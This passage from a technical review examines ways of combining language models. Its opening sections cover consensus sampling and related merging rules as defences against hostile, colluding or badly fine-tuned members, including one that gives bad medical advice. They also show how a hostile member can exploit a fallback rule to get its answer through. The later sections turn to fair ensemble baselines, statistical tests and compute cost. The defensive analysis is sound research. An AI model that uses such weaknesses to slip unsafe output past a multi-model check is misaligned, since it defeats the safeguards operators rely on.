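In the test with the jokes and opening words, taking the minimum of the two models' probabilities at each token produced the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never produced an unwanted opening. In a version with four models, only three of which had learned to add the joke, taking the minimum never produced the joke, but using a quorum of three produced it in 104 of 128 answers.

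The quorum has to be larger than the number of members that share a fault, and even then some harm can get through. Narang and colleagues trained between one and three of four models on bad medical advice and used a quorum of three:

| Models with bad medical training | Bad answers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 36 |

Another proposed rule applies to members that share a base model. It changes the base model's probability for a token only if all members changed it in the same direction, and it uses the smallest of their changes. With three of the four models badly trained, this rule kept the rate of bad medical answers between 2.5% and 5% across the tests, but it requires a sound base model.

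Merging at each token gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole text. If the merge takes the minimum of the models' probabilities, rescaling can multiply a token's probability by 1 divided by the overlap at that step. With an overlap of 0.8 at each of 100 tokens, these factors multiply to about 5 billion.

Such a factor is tolerable when the unwanted text is long and specific, as in copyright protection, where this line of research began. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) train two models on separate halves of the data, with each protected work in only one half, and combine them by the minimum or the product. In their test with a small language model, the minimum's guarantee loosened by an average of 0.228 bits per token, while the text had an entropy of about 3.2 bits per token. They roughly estimate that a particular 100-token passage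 would have a probability of around $2^{-322}$ without copying, and that merging would raise this to at most about $2^{-300}$. A harmful answer of one or two words may be far more likely to begin with, so the same reasoning doesn't rule it out.

*Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) shows that multiplying the models' probabilities with equal weights at each token can still let one model dominate and reproduce text it has memorized. Their method gives less weight to whichever model has assigned a higher probability to the text so far, and it reduced copying more than 25-fold.

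If the operator knows that one particular model is safe, a guarantee without abstention is possible. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, let a stronger but riskier model pull each token's distribution away from the safe model's by a limited amount:

$$\min_{p}\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{risky}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{safe}}) \le k_t$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $k_t$ is the budget for token *t*. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the total for the text stays below a chosen limit. The method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and the safe model. Pairing a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters with Llama 3.1 (70 billion) took 1.1 times as long as running the large model alone. But the limit applies to the average divergence over possible texts, and the method offers no protection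 if the supposedly safe model is the hostile one.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of consensus sampling that always answers. Reliable Consensus Sampling runs the same *R* rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If every round fails, it takes up to *s* of them with the highest acceptance probabilities. From these it returns the one for which the *k* − *s* largest model probabilities have the highest sum. The risk bound gains a second term:

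$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S} p_i(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats the new term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks quickly as *R* grows. This is true if *Z* is reasonably large, but on long texts *Z* can be so small that nearly every answer comes from the fallback.

The fallback can also favor a hostile model. In the running example, *k* − *s* is 1, so the fallback chooses the candidate with the highest probability from any single model. Whenever *u* is among the candidates, the fallback chooses it, because the hostile model gives it a probability of 1. At *R* = 1, the method returns whatever it draws, so it is identical to the plain mixture and returns *u* in 33% of cases. At *R* = 2, it returns *u* in 29% of cases, whereas consensus sampling abstains in 36% of cases and never returns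 *u*.

The paper reports a large improvement in its "safe rate", the share of questions that receive an answer from a safe model. This measure counts an abstention as a failure. Separating abstentions from answers by unsafe models gives a different picture:

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% |
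| A minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling gave many more answers, and a larger share of them came from safe models. But it also gave users about twice as many answers from unsafe models. The method is therefore a reasonable choice only where a missing answer does about as much harm as an unsafe one. The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of real models, and their answers were not necessarily harmful.

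### Measuring abstention before deployment

An operator can estimate the worst rate of abstention without an actual attacker. With three models and *s* = 2, the operator replaces each member in turn with a dummy that gives zero probability to every answer the others write, and runs a few hundred questions from the intended task each time. No single hostile member could cause more abstentions than the worst of these three runs, apart from chance. The operator needs to count the abstentions directly rather than calculate them from an average *Z*. If *Z* is 0.8 on half the questions and zero on the rest, calculating from the average of 0.4 gives 8% unanswered after five rounds, but the true figure is 50%.

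## Comparing fairly and counting the cost

An ensemble takes more computation to run than any of its members, so beating one of them isn't enough to justify it. A fair test compares the ensemble with three baselines. The first is the best single member, which shows whether combining models was worthwhile. The second is that same member sampled repeatedly, with a vote over its answers and the same total computation as the ensemble. This shows whether the gain came from using different models or just from more attempts. The third is plain averaging, or an unweighted vote if the models return only text, which shows whether a consistency check adds anything.

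The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), three small open models propose answers, score each other's proposals and revise them over several rounds. The ensemble scored 80.0% on AIME 2025, which the paper presents as 48% better than the average member. But one member scored only 23.3%, which pulled the average down to 53.9%. The best member, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 74.2%, so the ensemble's gain over it was 5.8 points, or fewer than two of the thirty problems.

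To show that the gain came from using different models, Pecerskis and Smirnovs also ran the procedure with three copies of one model. In their best rounds, the copies scored 72.4 per cent and the mix of models scored 82.5. However, the copied model was Qwen3-8B, which scored ten points below GPT-OSS-20B on its own. In *Best-of-∞*, a majority vote over five samples of GPT-OSS-20B scored 85.4 per cent on the same problems. The two papers used different settings, so these scores aren't directly comparable, but they show why every baseline should run in the same setup as the ensemble.

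### What counts as equal compute

Counting samples is a poor way to measure compute. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps the number of samples fixed and studies how resource use changes with the number of calls and the batch size. Samples from one model can run in a single batch that loads the model's weights once per step, whereas different models must each load their own weights. It is therefore better to compare methods at equal time, energy or price.

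The repeated-sampling baseline should also be able to stop early. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence in its answers to decide when to stop. With a small Gemma model on GSM8K, this reduced computation by up to 70% compared with a fixed number of samples, without lowering accuracy.

With a strong model, one answer may be nearly as good as many. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that sampling up to 20 answers from Gemini 2.5 models improved accuracy by only 0.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and by 1.6% on MATH-500. The cost rose almost in proportion to the number of samples.

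### Different models or more samples of the best one

Researchers have debated this question mainly for Mixture of Agents, where one model, the aggregator, writes the final answer from the others' proposals. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, found that answers from six different models worked better than six samples from one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found the opposite when they sampled only the strongest of the six models, a method they call Self-MoA. Both papers used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a grader based on GPT-4 compares answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. These are the win rates in per cent:

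| Answers given to the aggregator | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| Repeated samples of Qwen1.5-110B | 56.7 | – |
| Repeated samples of WizardLM, the strongest model | 63.8 | 65.7 |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Wang and colleagues don't name the model they repeated in their main comparison, but its score is identical to Qwen's in another of their tests. In that other test, repeated samples from WizardLM beat the mix. Both papers' data therefore favor repeating the best model, although the 2.5-point lead in the earlier paper could be chance.

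Li and colleagues also tried 13 mixes of three specialized models on general knowledge (MMLU), code (CRUX) and mathematics (MATH). The table shows the best mix for each task, chosen with hindsight:

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.16 | 49.51 | 69.57 |
| Best of 13 mixes | 68.90 | 47.00 | 67.62 |
| Repeated samples of the best model | 69.01 | 50.75 | 68.42 |

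On code and mathematics, no mix beat a single answer from the specialist. On mathematics, even repeated sampling did worse than that one answer, probably because the aggregator was a general model that was much weaker at mathematics. When the specialist was also the aggregator, the score rose to 69.80.

Mixing models is more likely to beat repeating a single model when nobody knows which specialist a question needs. Li and colleagues simulated this by averaging scores across the three tasks and repeating the model with the best overall average. Two of the 13 mixes beat that baseline, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, but differences that small are well within what chance could produce.

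Combining two equally good models gave mixed results. On MMLU, combining three answers each from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 scored 70.73%, which was better than six answers from Qwen2 alone (69.01%) but worse than six from Llama alone (71.27%). In another test, adding Llama after 30 answers from Qwen2 raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model about 5% weaker than Qwen2 lowered it by more than 1.5%.

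Li and colleagues also fitted a linear model to about 70 mixes per task. Results improved with both the average quality of the proposing models and the variety of their answers, but a typical difference in quality mattered 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical difference in variety.

The strongest evidence for mixing models comes from reasoning models. In *Best-of-∞*, a weighted vote of five models on GPQA-Diamond's science questions beat every member given the same number of samples, when that number was at least five. However, the weights were tuned for that benchmark, and when weights were learned on one year's AIME, the vote often failed to beat the best member on the next year's.

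The most recent broad comparison supports starting with one strong model. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested 24 ensembles of image-and-text models on 20 datasets. Their program selects the answer with the highest confidence score. One score is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

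With this score, choosing among three answers from Qwen3.5-9B in its reasoning mode gave 70.0 per cent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. Choosing between one answer from Qwen and one from GLM-4.6V, another model, gave 70.7. But a slightly different way of computing confidence lowered the mixed pair's score to 62.4, almost exactly what GLM scored alone. Qwen without its reasoning mode scored 72.3 with a single answer, better than either ensemble. Smith and Ferrie recommend combining different models only when the conditions of use are well understood, because choosing among answers from one strong model can do no worse than that model's ordinary answers.

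### How large chance differences are

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For accuracy *a* on *n* questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score lies within two standard errors of the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error |
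|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 3,610 | 30% | 0.8 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 82% | 1.1 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 75% | 1.9 points |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 90% | 5.5 points |

Using only part of a benchmark increases the standard error. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 randomly chosen GSM8K questions to measure time, memory and energy. That is reasonable for its purpose, but at 82% accuracy the standard error would be 2.7 points, which is too large to detect most of the gains claimed for ensembles.

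Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't remove this error. *Best-of-∞* reports its score of 85.4 per cent on AIME with a margin of 2.0 points over 16 trials. This margin measures how much the score would vary on the same thirty problems, so it doesn't show how well the method would do on new ones.

### The paired test

The standard errors above overstate the uncertainty when two systems answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. A paired test looks only at questions where exactly one system is right. Let *b* be the number of the best member's wrong answers that the ensemble corrects, and *c* the number of right answers that it spoils. If the two systems were equally good, each changed result would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how surprising the difference is:

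$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value above about 2 or below about −2 would occur by chance roughly 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 changed results, calculating the exact coin-toss probability is better.

CoRE's largest lead over the best member on GSM8K was 1.31 points, or 17 questions. Whether that is convincing depends on how many answers changed, as these invented counts show:

| Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
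|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 21 | 17 | 4% |
| 108 | 91 | 17 | 26% |

Readers can't work out these counts from the accuracy scores alone, so papers should publish the results for each question. For scores such as ROUGE, which aren't simply right or wrong, a paired bootstrap serves the same purpose. It draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the systems' scores. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the margin of error. When systems sample their answers, researchers should first average each question's score over several runs.

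Testing many ensembles makes false alarms likely. With 48 comparisons and a 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if no ensemble differed from its best member. Holm's correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on.

### Choosing members on the benchmark that is reported

Trying many ensembles and reporting the best one inflates its score. Suppose ten ensembles are exactly as good as the best member, and each measured difference has a standard error of 0.6 points. If these errors were independent, the highest-scoring ensemble would appear to beat that member by about 0.9 points on average. Testing all ten on the same questions makes the errors correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

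*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested many pairs of forecasters, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini noticeably outperformed the better of its two members, with a correlation of 0.77 against 0.74. The difference was not statistically significant, and the evidence is weaker still because this pair was the one success among many.

Zeng and colleagues chose the best two or three models for each benchmark by their scores on that same benchmark. This hardly affects the comparison between CoRE and plain averaging, since both combine the same models. It also raises the best-member baseline, because the best member was chosen using those scores too.

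Choosing the ensemble on some questions and reporting results on others avoids selection bias. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) does this for models that predict which parts of a document readers pay attention to. Over 50 random splits, it picked the best method on half of the documents and tested it on the other half. The combination of models was picked in 98% of the splits, and it led by 0.0167 on the unseen half, about the same as its lead of 0.0159 on the full set. Leaving out the best model did not remove the advantage. This is good evidence that the combination beats a single model, but the test did not compare the combination with repeated runs of that model.

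Limits on the search can also exclude the most important baseline. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compares 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. Using five forecasts every time makes the comparison fair in one respect, but no model may supply more than three, so the options don't include taking all five from the best model.

### What an ensemble costs to run

Zeng and colleagues write that CoRE works "with no additional cost", meaning that it uses essentially no more resources than a plain ensemble. Every model must still stay in memory and run for each token. At two bytes per parameter, three models with 8, 7 and 7 billion parameters take up about 44 GB, not counting the stored results for text they have already read.

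Voting on whole answers takes as much computation but is easier to run in parallel, because the models exchange nothing until they finish. The user then waits for the slowest model. Judges, follow-up questions about confidence and extra rounds of discussion all require more computation.

### Running one member per token

Fu and colleagues get the same token probabilities as plain averaging by picking one model at random for each token, according to the weights, and sampling from that model alone. The chosen model must first process all the tokens the others have generated since its last turn, but it can do so in a single pass that takes about as long as generating one token.

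These are the speeds on H100 graphics cards, in tokens per second:

| Method | Two Qwen models | OpenChat, DeepSeek and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| A single model | 63.68 | 54.42 |
| All members, one after another | 32.71 | 17.21 |
| All members at once, on separate cards | 34.58 | 31.55 |
| One random member per token | 58.25 | 46.17 |

Accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the full average in every test, sometimes above it and sometimes below. On GSM8K, for example, the three different models scored 69.86 per cent this way and 69.20 with the full average, while the best member alone scored 68.02. The method saves time but not memory, since any member may be needed next.

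The program also has to sample, because greedy decoding needs the most probable token in the averaged distribution, which the program can't find without every model's probabilities. The match is exact only if each model's distribution can be translated without using the others. UniTE's list of candidates comes from all the models, so its match is approximate.

Agreement checks lose most of this saving because they compare the models' probabilities. CoRE can't calculate its weights from one model, and the product rule needs every member's probabilities because any member can veto a token. SAFE's verifiers have to process each draft, though they don't have to generate it.

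Part of the saving may be recoverable. Fu and colleagues show that if a merged distribution always gives each token at least $\lambda$ times the probability that one model gives it, the program can sample from that model alone with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise, it runs all the models and samples from what remains:

$$p_{\text{rest}}(v)=\frac{p_{\text{ens}}(v)-\lambda\,p_{\text{main}}(v)}{1-\lambda}$$

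CoRE meets this condition with $\lambda = 0.5$, because the main model always gets at least half the weight and the filter only lowers the assistants' share. When sampling, a program could therefore skip the assistants for half the tokens without changing CoRE's output distribution. This shortcut doesn't work for the product rule, which can reduce any token's probability to almost nothing. Fu and colleagues leave testing such extensions to future work.

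### How far the evidence reaches

Most tests of token-level merging use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Some benchmarks have also become too easy to be informative. *Best-of-∞* leaves out GSM8K for this reason, even though the models it tests have at most 32 billion parameters.

Tests of the strongest commercial models in 2026 mostly combine finished answers, rankings or forecasts, so they provide little evidence about merging tokens. For instance, *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) has GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro vote on the better of two candidates in AI research, with three runs per model. In an alternative to voting, Claude reads all the arguments and decides, with instructions not to defer to the majority.

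Combining models may also help less at the frontier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares leading models from July and August 2026 on fourteen benchmarks. The best overall, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6% of the top score on each benchmark. Picking the best model for each benchmark would add only 2.4 points, and choosing between Sol and Claude Fable 5 would be enough to get them. Picking a model for each question could add more, because the weaker model on a benchmark may still answer some questions that the stronger one gets wrong. Results from small models don't show how much of that gain a vote or a merge could capture.

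### A checklist for accepting an ensemble

1. Choose the members, weights, prompts and merging rule on one set of questions, and report results on another.
2. Run the best single member in the same setup, including its other modes, such as reasoning switched on or off.
3. Give that member the same time or budget for repeated samples, with a rule for stopping early.
4. Compare any agreement check with plain averaging or an unweighted vote, and with a fixed weight that favors the main model.
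5. Count the corrected and spoiled answers, apply a paired test, and state how many ensembles were tried.
6. Measure the memory, the waiting time and the price per answer under the expected load.
7. Accept the ensemble only if its lead over both single-model baselines is worth the extra cost, and repeat the test whenever a member or the prompt changes.
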